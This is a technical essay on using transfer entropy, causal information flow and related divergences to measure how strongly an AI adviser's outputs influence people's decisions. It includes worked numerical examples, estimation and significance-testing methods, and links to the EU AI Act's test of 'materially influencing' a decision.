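# Transfer entropy and causal information flow as measures of an AI output's influence

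## What has to be measured, and the terms needed to measure it

Transfer entropy and causal information flow are two information-theoretic measures of how one variable relates to another, both expressed in bits. Transfer entropy measures how much a source's past improves a prediction of a target's next state. Causal information flow, as Ay and Polani defined it in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006), measures how much the target changes when someone intervenes to set the source. An auditor could apply either measure to an AI system by treating the system's output as the source and what people do afterward as the target. The result would represent the system's influence. A third candidate, the with-and-without divergence, is a distance between what happens when the output is released and what happens when someone withholds it.

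The simplest system worth auditing is an adviser that can only recommend option 1 or option 2 to a person, who then chooses. For example, the person might be a purchasing manager and the options two suppliers. The adviser could influence the manager's choice, and so cause harm, even though it signs no contracts and its operator may say that it "only informs". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, concedes that the answers still affect the world because they inform people who act. Whether the adviser only informs is therefore an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to measure influence.

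The claim also has legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted by the legal site Data Protection Report in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The system must also meet one of four conditions, such as doing only a preparatory task. The Act's *Recital 53* explains "not materially influencing" in terms of cause and effect, as having no "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making".

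The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, mostly sort systems by the kind of output they produce. A tool that points an official to the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but one that makes a specific recommendation on the case plays a decisive role and may not. The provider makes this assessment before the system goes on the market, based on the system's intended purpose. (The Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding, and the rules for these systems now start in December 2027.) This seems a reasonable way to classify systems in advance, but it does not show how much an output influences actual decisions. A recommendation that every reader ignores would count as decisive, while a slanted selection of background material that changes every decision might count as preparatory unless someone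 checked its effect.

Designers of AI systems that only predict need the same kind of check. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that forecasts the effects of its own answers without choosing answers for the sake of those effects. A guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted harm of giving it exceeds the predicted harm of abstaining by more than a threshold. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, warns against treating influence itself as the fault, since people consult a question-answering AI in order to be influenced by it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would come true if announced, and he worries that the system could pick between them. A high influence score in an audit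 is therefore not bad in itself, since a flood warning, for example, fails if it influences no one.

### Four questions about influence

An auditor who wants to know how much the adviser influences the manager might start by asking only whether the output predicts the choice. A record of past recommendations and purchases is enough to answer that. If the manager usually buys from supplier 1 when the adviser recommends it, the recommendation predicts the choice well. But it might predict just as well for a manager who never opens the message, because the adviser and the manager both read the same price list.

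To find out whether a different output would change the manager's choice, somebody has to swap one recommendation for the other or know enough about the manager to predict the swap's effect. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) distinguish "if I know the state of the source" from "if I change the state of the source", and complain that researchers keep using measures of one to draw conclusions about the other.

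Comparing an output with silence can give a different result from comparing it with another output. Suppose any message from the adviser, whichever supplier it names, makes the manager put off the purchase for a week. Swapping the recommendations then changes nothing, but withholding them would remove the delay. *When not to help* (2025) uses the contrast between advice and silence to model human–AI teamwork. A person faces a series of yes-or-no decisions, and the AI either gives advice or withholds it. Without advice, the chance of a correct decision depends only on the task. Heitzig likewise uses a refusal to answer as the no-information baseline.

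Sometimes the concern is the effect of a single output. The manager bought from supplier 1 on Tuesday, the supplier went bankrupt, and the firm wants to know whether Tuesday's recommendation was to blame. The firm can't learn this from an average over a thousand purchases.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Predicting the choice from the output belongs to seeing. Working out how choices would be distributed under another output, or under none, belongs to doing. Working out the effect of Tuesday's recommendation, given what the manager actually did, belongs to imagining. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that each level requires strictly stronger assumptions or data than the one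 below.

### Entropy, information and divergence

In the definitions below, outputs and choices are random variables, meaning that each possible value has some probability. Logarithms are base 2, so information is measured in bits.

Entropy measures how uncertain one variable is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) describes entropy as the smallest average number of bits per entry that can encode a list of draws. So a record of a thousand tosses of the biased coin would compress to about 469 bits.

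Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. If X is a fair coin and Y is a report of it that is right 90% of the time, they share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This shared information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which variable came first.

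Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a further variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditioning on a third variable can decrease or increase the information two variables share. In an example from Ay and Polani, X and Y both copy a fair coin W, so they share 1 bit, but 0 bits once W is known. If X and Z are independent fair coins, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, then X alone gives 0 bits about Y, but 1 bit once Z is known.

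The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

With P at 90/10 and Q at 50/50, D(P‖Q) is 0.531 bits while D(Q‖P) is 0.737, so the order matters. The divergence is infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out. (The 0.531 turned up before for a reason. Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between Y's distribution given X and Y's distribution overall, and the X of the coin report moves Y from 50/50 to 90/10.)

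The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinity by measuring each distribution against their average R = ½(P + Q):

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖R) + ½ D(Q‖R)

For the same pair, R is 70/30 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.147 bits. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) relates this divergence to mutual information. If a fair coin toss picks P or Q, and somebody sees only one outcome drawn from the chosen distribution, the divergence is the number of bits they learn, on average, about the toss. The toss contains only one bit of information, so the divergence cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when P and Q have no outcome in common.

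### Causal graphs and interventions

These formulas contain no information about causes, which has to come from a causal graph. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, count X as a direct cause of Y if intervening on X changes the distribution of Y even when every other variable is held fixed. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities across all nodes gives the probability of any full set of values for the variables.

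Suppose an office assistant program sometimes suggests working late. Half of all days have a deadline, and the program suggests working late on 80% of deadline days and 20% of other days. On deadline days, staff stay late 90% of the time with the suggestion and 80% without it. On other days, the figures are 20% and 10%. The graph has three arrows: deadline to suggestion, deadline to staying late, and suggestion to staying late. The probability that a day has a deadline, the program makes the suggestion, and staff stay late is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

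The deadline is a common cause, meaning that it affects both the output and the outcome, so the two are correlated whether or not one affects the other. In the raw record, staff stay late on 76% of days with a suggestion and 24% of days without one. Deadlines cause most of that 52-percentage-point gap.

An intervention, written do(x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. This deletes every arrow into X on the graph and removes only the rule for X from the product of rules. If the office manager always switched the suggestion on, staff would stay late on 55% of days, and if the manager always switched it off, on 45%. The suggestion therefore raises the probability of staying late by 10 percentage points. P(stay | do(suggestion)) is 0.55, while P(stay | suggestion) is 0.76. Janzing and colleagues note that the two kinds of probability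 are equal when the association between X and Y comes entirely from X acting on Y, with no common cause.

Sometimes one can get the 0.55 without touching the switch. The back-door adjustment takes a set of recorded variables U and averages over them at their ordinary frequencies:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u), summed over all u

For the office this is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. Lizier and Prokopenko require that U contain no effects of X and that it block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The office has one such path, from the suggestion back to the deadline and on to staying late, and fixing the deadline blocks it. The data must also contain every combination that the formula needs. If the program had made its suggestion on every deadline day, there would be no record of a deadline day without one, and the formula could not give the 45%.

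### The two versions of the adviser

In the adviser example, the person starts each round with a leaning M towards option 1 or option 2, set by a fair coin toss independent of earlier rounds. The adviser knows the person's tastes, and its recommendation A matches M with probability 0.9. The person then makes a choice B.

In version 1, the person ignores A and follows M with probability 0.9. The graph has arrows from M to A and from M to B, but none between A and B. In version 2, the person follows A with probability 0.82 and otherwise does the opposite, so the arrows run from M to A and from A to B. Without advice, the person follows M with probability 0.9 in both versions.

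In version 1 the recommendation and the choice agree if both match the leaning or both miss it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In version 2 they agree with probability 0.82 because that is how the person behaves. Here are all the possibilities:

| What happens in a round | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A matches M, and B matches both | 0.810 | 0.738 |
| A matches M, and B goes against both | 0.090 | 0.162 |
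| A goes against M, and B sides with M | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| A goes against M, and B sides with A | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| A and B agree (first and last rows) | 0.820 | 0.820 |

Both options are equally likely throughout, so every pairing of a recommendation with a choice has the same probability in the two versions. Rounds are also independent, so an auditor cannot use a log of recommendations and choices, however long, to distinguish a person who ignores the adviser from one who relies on it. Recording the person's leaning, M, would distinguish them. In the one round in ten where the recommendation goes against the leaning, the person follows the leaning 90% of the time in version 1 and the recommendation 82% of the time in version 2. But most auditors will not have M, because it is in the person's head.

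Someone who knows that version 2 is true still cannot say what a single recommendation did. Suppose that the adviser recommended option 1 and the person took it. The person may follow the recommendation in 82% of rounds and do the opposite in the other 18%. In that case they were following it in this round, and would certainly have taken option 2 if the adviser had recommended it. Or the person may listen in only 64% of rounds and in the rest have already settled on an option, each one equally often. That person also agrees with the adviser in 64% + 18% = 82% of rounds, and would give the same results in any experiment that sets the recommendation. But the chance that the recommendation made the difference is now 0.64/0.82, or 78%. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) writes this kind of probability as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x in a case where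 x′ and y′ actually occurred. To compute it, an auditor has to assume something about how the person decides.

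## Computing transfer entropy from a record of outputs and behaviour

Most audits will start from a log of what the system recommended and what people then did. The mutual information between recommendations and actions is easy to compute, but it has no direction, so it can't distinguish an adviser whom people follow from one that repeats whatever they last bought. It also counts patterns that the recommendations and actions merely have in common. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) addressed both problems by introducing transfer entropy, which measures how much the source improves a forecast of the target that already uses the target's own past.

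With the adviser's outputs A as the source and the person's choices B as the target, the definition is a conditional mutual information:

T(A→B) = I(Bₙ₊₁; Aₙ⁽ˡ⁾ | Bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) = H(Bₙ₊₁ | Bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Bₙ₊₁ | Bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, Aₙ⁽ˡ⁾)

Bₙ₊₁ is the person's next choice, Bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ their last k choices, and Aₙ⁽ˡ⁾ the last l outputs. H(Bₙ₊₁ | Bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) is a forecaster's uncertainty about the next choice when they know only the recent choices. The entropy subtracted from it is their uncertainty when they also know the recent outputs. The difference can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when the outputs add nothing to the forecast. Schreiber suggests setting l to k or 1, usually 1 because that is easier to compute.

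In one of his simulations, each site in a row responded to its neighbour on one side. At one strength of coupling, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring sites then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy between them was zero because each site's own past already predicted its next state.

The history length k determines how much of the target's past counts as already known. Suppose a buyer always orders twice from supplier 1, then twice from supplier 2, and so on, and a program that has learned the pattern announces the next supplier each time. With k = 1, the last order doesn't determine the next one but the announcement does, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. With k = 2, the last two orders already determine the next, so the transfer entropy is 0. A short history can therefore make information that was already in the target's past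 appear to come from the source. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) says that k should in general go to infinity, and Lizier and Prokopenko agree but add that in practice it has to be finite.

If the log also includes a common cause Z, such as the price list that both the adviser and the manager read, Schreiber suggests conditioning on Z too. This gives the conditional transfer entropy, I(Bₙ₊₁; Aₙ⁽ˡ⁾ | Bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, Zₙ), which helps only with common causes that are in the log.

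### The adviser example

In each round the recommendation comes before the choice, so Aₙ is the recommendation the person has just received and Bₙ₊₁ is the choice that follows. With k = l = 1, the calculation has three steps.

1. Rounds are independent, so the previous choice doesn't help to predict the next one, and both options are equally likely. The uncertainty without the recommendation is H(Bₙ₊₁ | Bₙ) = 1 bit.
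2. The choice agrees with the recommendation 82% of the time. The uncertainty with the recommendation is −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = 0.235 + 0.445 = 0.680 bits.
3. The transfer entropy is 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits per round.

The transfer entropy is also the average of the values for single rounds. When the person agrees with the adviser, the recommendation raises the forecast probability of that choice from 0.5 to 0.82, which gives log₂(0.82/0.5) = 0.714 bits. When the person disagrees, it lowers the probability of their choice from 0.5 to 0.18, which gives −1.474 bits. Weighting these values by 82% and 18% gives 0.585 − 0.265 = 0.320 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko call these single-round values local transfer entropies, and they can be negative even though the average cannot.

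The two versions of the adviser produce the same log, so the transfer entropy from recommendations to choices is 0.32 bits whether the person relies on the recommendation or ignores it. From choices to later recommendations, it is 0 in both versions because rounds are independent. So even in version 1 the measure has a clear direction from adviser to person, but only because the recommendation comes before the choice.

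### Granger causality and directed information

Granger causality, developed in economics decades earlier, is a version of the same idea. The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1956 that one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other, and the economist Clive Granger turned this proposal into a statistical test. The test usually fits two linear regressions, one that predicts the target from its own past and one that also uses the source's past. The measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first regression's error variance to the second's.

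Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that this number is exactly twice the transfer entropy when all the variables are jointly Gaussian and both measures use natural logarithms. In bits, the relation is

T = ½ log₂ (error variance without the source / error variance with the source)

so outputs that halve the error variance carry 0.5 bits. For other kinds of data, a non-zero Granger causality still implies a non-zero transfer entropy, but the reverse can fail. An output that made people's spending more erratic without changing its average would have transfer entropy, and a linear regression could miss it.

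For roughly Gaussian data, such as the logarithm of daily spending, the regression is probably the better tool because statisticians know how its estimate varies from sample to sample. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy.

The Gaussian case also shows how an output that matters can have low transfer entropy. Suppose that variation in the output moves the target's next value as much as random noise does. If the output is uncorrelated with the target's present value, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. With a correlation of 0.9, it drops to about 0.13 bits, because the target's past already contains most of the output's information about the next value. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a correlation penalty that applies to both measures.

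Directed information comes from communication engineering. James Massey introduced it in 1990 for channels with feedback, where the receiver's replies affect what the sender transmits next. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, show that, per time step, it splits into two parts:

directed information = transfer entropy + same-step information

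Same-step information is the information the source and target share within a single time step once both their pasts are known. It is symmetric, so it doesn't indicate which came first. This matters when choosing the length of a time step.

### From a log to an estimate

Suppose the adviser's log records only dates, with one recommendation and one choice per day. An auditor who uses each day's recommendation to predict the next day's choice will get a transfer entropy of 0, because all 0.32 bits are now same-step information. The auditor can fix this by ordering the log by events and pairing each choice with the last output before it. If the log doesn't show which came first within a day, no estimator can recover the direction of influence.

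The target variable should be the behaviour the audit is about, such as a purchase rather than the click before it. The outputs and the behaviour must both vary, because with a source history of one step (l = 1), transfer entropy can't exceed the entropy of either series. If an adviser recommended option 1 in every round, its transfer entropy would be zero even if the person always followed the advice. Reporting the entropies of both series next to the result lets readers spot such cases.

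A reasonable way to choose k is to raise it until the estimate stops changing, but there are usually too few data to reach that point. With two options and l = 1, the auditor has to count how often each of 2ᵏ⁺² combinations of past choices, output and next choice occurs. That is 8 combinations for k = 1, 128 for k = 5 and 4,096 for k = 10.

The simplest estimator counts how often each combination occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. Its results are too high in small samples, because chance makes some outputs look informative. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each entropy in the formula, where m is the number of combinations that occur and N is the number of observations. With two options, the correction lowers the transfer entropy by 2ᵏ/(2N ln 2) bits if every combination occurs. In a log of 1,000 rounds, the reduction is 0.0014 bits for k = 1 and 0.023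 bits for k = 5.

Continuous quantities such as prices or durations need other estimators. Barnett and colleagues warn that cutting the range into bins often fails to converge on the right value, and that nearest-neighbour methods rely on their own assumptions. Free toolkits such as JIDT and IDTxl implement these methods.

To test whether the value is higher than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the outputs into random order, leaves the choices alone and computes the transfer entropy again. Each shuffled series is called a surrogate. With 200 surrogates, the result is significant at the 5% level if at most nine of them match or exceed the real value. The smallest p-value that 200 surrogates can give is 1/201, or about 0.005. An auditor who tests 20 users at once and divides the 5% level equally among them needs p-values below 0.0025, which requires at least 400 surrogates per user.

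### When the shuffle test fails

The shuffle test assumes that the log is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same throughout. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when that assumption is false. They trained simulated agents by trial and error in two games, a social dilemma and a coordination game. Like most such agents, these acted at random at first and explored less as training went on. The researchers then paired agents from separate runs, so neither agent in a pair could have influenced the other. At the 5% level, the test should have flagged about 100 of the 2,000 pairs in each game, but it flagged all 2,000 in the social dilemma and 1,999 in the coordination game.

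The cause is that both series change over time. An agent's action partly indicates how far training has progressed, and therefore what the other agent is likely to be doing. Shuffling the source over the whole run removes this information, so the real pair always looks more predictable than its surrogates. The effect doesn't depend on learning or games. Papadopoulos and Psannis found it in all 2,000 pairs of artificial yes-or-no series in which the chance of a "yes" fell from 50% to about 2%, but in only 5.8% of pairs when they held the chance constant at the same average. It made no difference whether the two series drifted in the same direction.

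Logs from a new AI product probably drift similarly, as the provider updates the model and users change their habits. The false positives in the social dilemma had a median of only 0.012 bits, so drift on that scale wouldn't explain a value like 0.32. But it could make a weak or absent influence look certain. Requiring a minimum effect size is a poor remedy, because a cutoff high enough to remove every false positive would also have discarded 22% of the genuine links in the social dilemma.

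Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies. An analyst can drop the early part of the log, where the drift is steepest. Another option is to shuffle the source only within short blocks of time, so that the surrogates drift as the real series does. Or the analyst can add the time block to the condition, as with any other common cause, and also shuffle within blocks. These are the shares of unconnected pairs that each remedy flagged:

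| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within 32 blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

They recommend shuffling within blocks, the only remedy that stayed at about 5% in the original versions of both games, though the middle column shows that it doesn't fully solve the problem. It was also the best at detecting weak links. When they made one agent copy the other's previous action 4% of the time in the social dilemma, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, compared with 58% for conditioning and 48.5% for dropping the early rounds. At a copying rate of 2%, all three detected fewer than half, so a non-significant result doesn't show that influence is absent.

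Block shuffling has two weaknesses that matter for an audit. If behaviour changes quickly within a block, false positives return, reaching 32% in one test. If the influence is slow, the surrogates contain it too, and block shuffling misses part of it. In a test with a slow link, block shuffling detected 43% of cases, while dropping the early rounds detected 57.5%. An audit that shuffles within months could therefore miss the influence of an assistant that changes people's habits over several months.

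An auditor can copy this experiment's design by pairing the outputs shown to one user with the choices of another user who never saw them. If many more than 5% of these pairs are significant, drift or some shared circumstance is producing the results, and the values for the real pairs are suspect too.

### Outputs and behaviour in the form of text

Counting combinations doesn't work for a chatbot, because hardly any message occurs twice. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) instead uses a language model as the forecaster. The model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a message by the target, given the conversation so far. It then repeats the calculation with the target's tokens blocked from attending directly to the source's recent messages. The difference between the two log-probabilities, in bits per token,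 is averaged over messages to give the semantic transfer entropy. This is positive if the source's words made the target's words easier to predict.

Blocking attention has an advantage over deleting the source's messages, because deletion would change the position of everything after them and how the model represents it. But information can still leak through other messages that responded to the source, since these stay in view and the model's representations of them already reflect what the source wrote.

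The largest test on human conversations used 300 dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. To choose how far back to look, Goodall and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 25 turns, subtracted the value from dialogues in shuffled order, and took the shortest window that reached 95% of the peak, which was 16 turns. Transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the reverse direction, and it was higher from persuader to persuadee in 98% of the dialogues. With two other language models, the averages were 1.70 and 0.11, and 2.61 and 0.12. The direction seems robust, but the size depends on the model, and Goodall and colleagues advise using a single model throughout a study.

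The data do not show that higher values mean more persuasion. Of the 300 dialogues, 220 ended in a donation, but semantic transfer entropy didn't predict which ones in a regression reported in the paper's supplement (p = 0.84). Its correlation with donating was between 0.05 and 0.11 in the three models and never significant.

Several persuasion strategies were associated with lower transfer entropy. It was about half a standard deviation lower in dialogues where the persuader told a personal story, and appeals to credibility, small initial requests and practical information about donating had effects of −0.45 to −0.39. The main text and the supplement disagree on some of the significance levels, but personal stories are clearly significant in both. The researchers suggest that such messages are self-contained and so give little help in predicting the reply. People who received more information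 about donating were more likely to donate, yet an auditor who looked only at the text would have rated that strategy as less influential.

Semantic transfer entropy measures influence on what people write next, which may have little to do with what they do. A study of influence on donations or purchases should use those as the target.

High transfer entropy can also accompany worse outcomes. In 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change, transfer entropy from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the 23 low-quality sessions and 0.76 in the 110 high-quality ones. This fits the idea that poor therapists steer their clients instead of following them as good therapists do, but the low-quality group is small, and with one of the other two models the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

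The only experiment that manipulated the speakers used 3,000 dialogues written by a language model, which was instructed to make each speaker either flexible or rigid. Flexible speakers had slightly more effect on the other speaker's words, at 0.52 bits per token compared with 0.46 for rigid speakers. Goodall and colleagues present this only as a check that the measure responds to a known difference, because the generated text may also differ in superficial ways.

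The attention-blocking method needs more scrutiny before an audit relies on its absolute numbers. In a related analysis of student essays, the researchers measured how much information one premise gives about the claim it supports. They got 0.84 bits per token by deleting the text and 6.68 by blocking attention to it. They attribute the gap to shifted word positions and argue that positions can't shift in dialogues, where the text stays the same length in both runs. An auditor could check the method by blocking attention to an equally long stretch of irrelevant text and measuring how much the predictions worsen.

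Goodall and colleagues also say that the measure can be read as causal influence only if the conversation is stationary, the language model captures the relevant dependencies, and there is no hidden common cause, such as a shared topic. Two people discussing the same news story would probably not meet the last condition.

### What transfer entropy is good for

Transfer entropy needs only a log in which the order of events is clear. An auditor can compute it long after the events, without access to the AI system and without a model of how people make decisions. It also gives a separate value for each direction. If an assistant mostly recommends what a customer bought last time, the value from customer to assistant will tend to be larger, which a plain correlation wouldn't reveal.

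This makes transfer entropy an easy way to screen many users or products and decide where an experiment is worth running. It is also the right measure when the concern is prediction, for example if someone who could read a person's recommendations might use them to predict what that person will do.

In recordings of a sleeping patient with apnoea, Schreiber found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate, while time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions. The result fitted the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed some threshold. But he cautioned that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

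## Computing causal information flow

Transfer entropy gives 0.32 bits for both versions of the adviser because it uses only probabilities found in the log. Ay and Polani (2006 preprint, published in a journal in 2008) keep the formula for mutual information but apply it to the probabilities that would hold if someone set the output from outside. An auditor can get these probabilities from an experiment, or from a causal graph if enough of its variables are recorded to predict what the experiment would find.

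### From the causal graph to a number

The calculation starts from the product of rules that gives the joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

In version 1 of the adviser example, the person's choice b depends on their leaning m, so the joint distribution is P(m) P(a|m) P(b|m). In version 2, the choice depends on the recommendation a, so the joint distribution is P(m) P(a|m) P(b|a).

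Setting the recommendation to a deletes the factor P(a|m) and leaves the other factors as they were. Summing over the two possible leanings then gives the probability of each choice:

- Version 1: P(b | do(a)) = Σ P(m) P(b|m) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- Version 2: P(b | do(a)) = Σ P(m) P(b|a) = P(b|a), which is 0.82 if b agrees with a and 0.18 if it doesn't

Ay and Polani call the choice causally independent of the recommendation if P(b | do(a)) is the same for every a. This holds in version 1 but not in version 2. Unlike statistical independence, causal independence can hold in one direction only. In both versions the recommendation is causally independent of the choice, because forcing the person to take option 2 wouldn't change a recommendation that had already been given.

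The flow measures how far the system is from causal independence. Write P̄(b) = Σ P(a′) P(b | do(a′)) for the distribution of choices averaged over all the outputs. Then

I(A→B) = Σ P(a) Σ P(b | do(a)) log₂ [P(b | do(a)) / P̄(b)]

The inner sum, over b, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of choices that follow one output and the average distribution. The outer sum weights each output by how often it occurs.

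In version 1 every ratio inside the logarithm is 1, so the flow is 0 bits. In version 2 the average is 50/50 and each recommendation moves it to 82/18. The arithmetic is the same as for the transfer entropy, so the flow is also 0.320 bits. The two measures are equal in version 2 because the association between recommendation and choice comes entirely from the recommendation acting on the choice.

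For the office program that suggests working late, the mutual information between suggestions and staying late is 0.205 bits, most of it due to deadlines, and the flow is only 0.007 bits. Yet the suggestion raises the chance of staying late by ten percentage points, which could matter a great deal to the staff. When the difference in probability is small, the flow is roughly proportional to its square, so an auditor should report the probabilities alongside the bits.

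### Imposing other variables

An auditor might want to know how much of an output's influence remains when some other variable, S, can't change. Ay and Polani call this imposing S:

I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ P(s) Σ P(a | do(s)) Σ P(b | do(a), do(s)) log₂ [P(b | do(a), do(s)) / Σ P(a′ | do(s)) P(b | do(a′), do(s))]

The formula computes the flow from A to B as before, but with S fixed at each value s in turn, and then averages the results using the ordinary frequencies of S. The result is the total flow if S is empty and the direct effect if S contains every variable other than A and B.

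In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a source produces two symbols. The target copies one directly and receives the other through an intermediary. If the symbols are independent fair coin flips, the total flow from source to target is 2 bits. Imposing a value on the intermediary leaves 1 bit, the part that travels directly. In other systems, imposing a value on a variable increases the flow, which is one reason not to think of information as a liquid in pipes.

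Ay and Polani prove that if the flow from A to B is positive when S is imposed, then a directed path (a chain of arrows) runs from A to B without passing through S. Suppose an auditor imposes the messages that a colleague forwards to the manager and still finds a flow from the adviser to the manager. The adviser must then influence the manager by another route, such as a dashboard that the manager reads.

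Zero flow doesn't rule out a path, because effects along two routes can cancel. It implies causal independence when every value of S and every output has a positive probability. Ay and Polani state this condition only for S, but outputs need it too, since the flow, like transfer entropy, is zero for an adviser that always recommends option 1.

Their mediated-flow example shows how much the flow can depend on events that never happen. Here it is with the purchasing manager. A price list favours supplier 1 or supplier 2 with equal probability. The adviser and a colleague both read the list, and both always recommend the supplier it favours. The manager might use either of two rules:

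- Follow the adviser and ignore the colleague.
- Follow the two of them when they agree, and toss a coin when they differ.

They never differ, so the manager always buys from the favoured supplier and the two rules produce identical records. In the adviser example, recording the person's leaning would have resolved the ambiguity, but here the auditor can record every variable and still not know which rule the manager uses.

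We compute the flow from adviser to manager by imposing the colleague's recommendation, say supplier 1, which leaves the adviser equally likely to recommend either supplier. A manager who follows the adviser then buys from each supplier half the time, and the adviser's recommendation fully determines which, so the flow is 1 bit. A manager who uses the coin always buys from supplier 1 if the adviser recommends it, and does so half the time if the adviser recommends supplier 2. This manager therefore buys from supplier 1 with probability 0.75, which gives the choice an entropy of 0.811 bits. Once the adviser's recommendation is fixed, the remaining entropy is 0 bits for supplier 1 and 1 bit for supplier 2, or 0.5 bits on average, so the flow is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

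The conditional mutual information between adviser and manager, given the colleague's recommendation, is 0 under both rules, because the colleague's recommendation already reveals the adviser's. To distinguish 1 bit from 0.31 bits, somebody has to make the adviser and the colleague disagree, or find out another way what the manager would do if they disagreed.

### Which outputs to feed in

The flow depends on P(a), the probability assigned to each possible output. If the adviser in version 2 recommends option 1 in 99% of rounds, the flow falls from 0.320 to 0.014 bits, even though the person responds to each recommendation as before.

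*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a lottery. Winning has a large effect on a person's spending, but the lottery's outcome can't give more information about spending than the outcome's own entropy, which is about 0.0000025 bits when the odds of winning are one in ten million. The paper distinguishes the effect of winning the lottery from the effect of the lottery.

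Philosophers of science found the same dependence when they tried to measure causal specificity, the degree to which different states of a cause lead to different states of its effect. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, identify it with the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect, and apply this measure to DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make RNA. They show that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. An auditor who reports a flow without the input distribution therefore leaves its definition incomplete.

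The obvious choice is the distribution of outputs in actual use. Janzing and colleagues call the influence measured this way factual influence. Potential influence instead uses the distribution that maximizes the information. That maximum is the channel capacity, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds numerically. In version 2, the capacity is 0.320 bits however often the adviser recommends option 1. Janzing and colleagues prefer factual influence, partly because capacity can depend on outputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate.

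Factual influence is the effect a system's outputs have had so far, while potential influence is the effect they could have if someone, or the system itself, chose them to steer people. An audit of past harm requires the factual figure, and a decision about releasing a system whose outputs may change also requires the potential one. Nobody can test every message a chatbot could send, so the capacity calculated from a tested sample is only a lower bound on its potential influence.

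If the auditor uses a uniform distribution, which feeds in every output equally often, the result depends on how the auditor lists the outputs, so the uniform distribution is not a neutral compromise. Suppose that 99 of 100 possible messages leave the manager buying from supplier 1 and one message makes the manager switch to supplier 2. The uniform distribution gives 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit. If the auditor merged the 99 equivalent messages into a single output, the uniform distribution would also give 1 bit.

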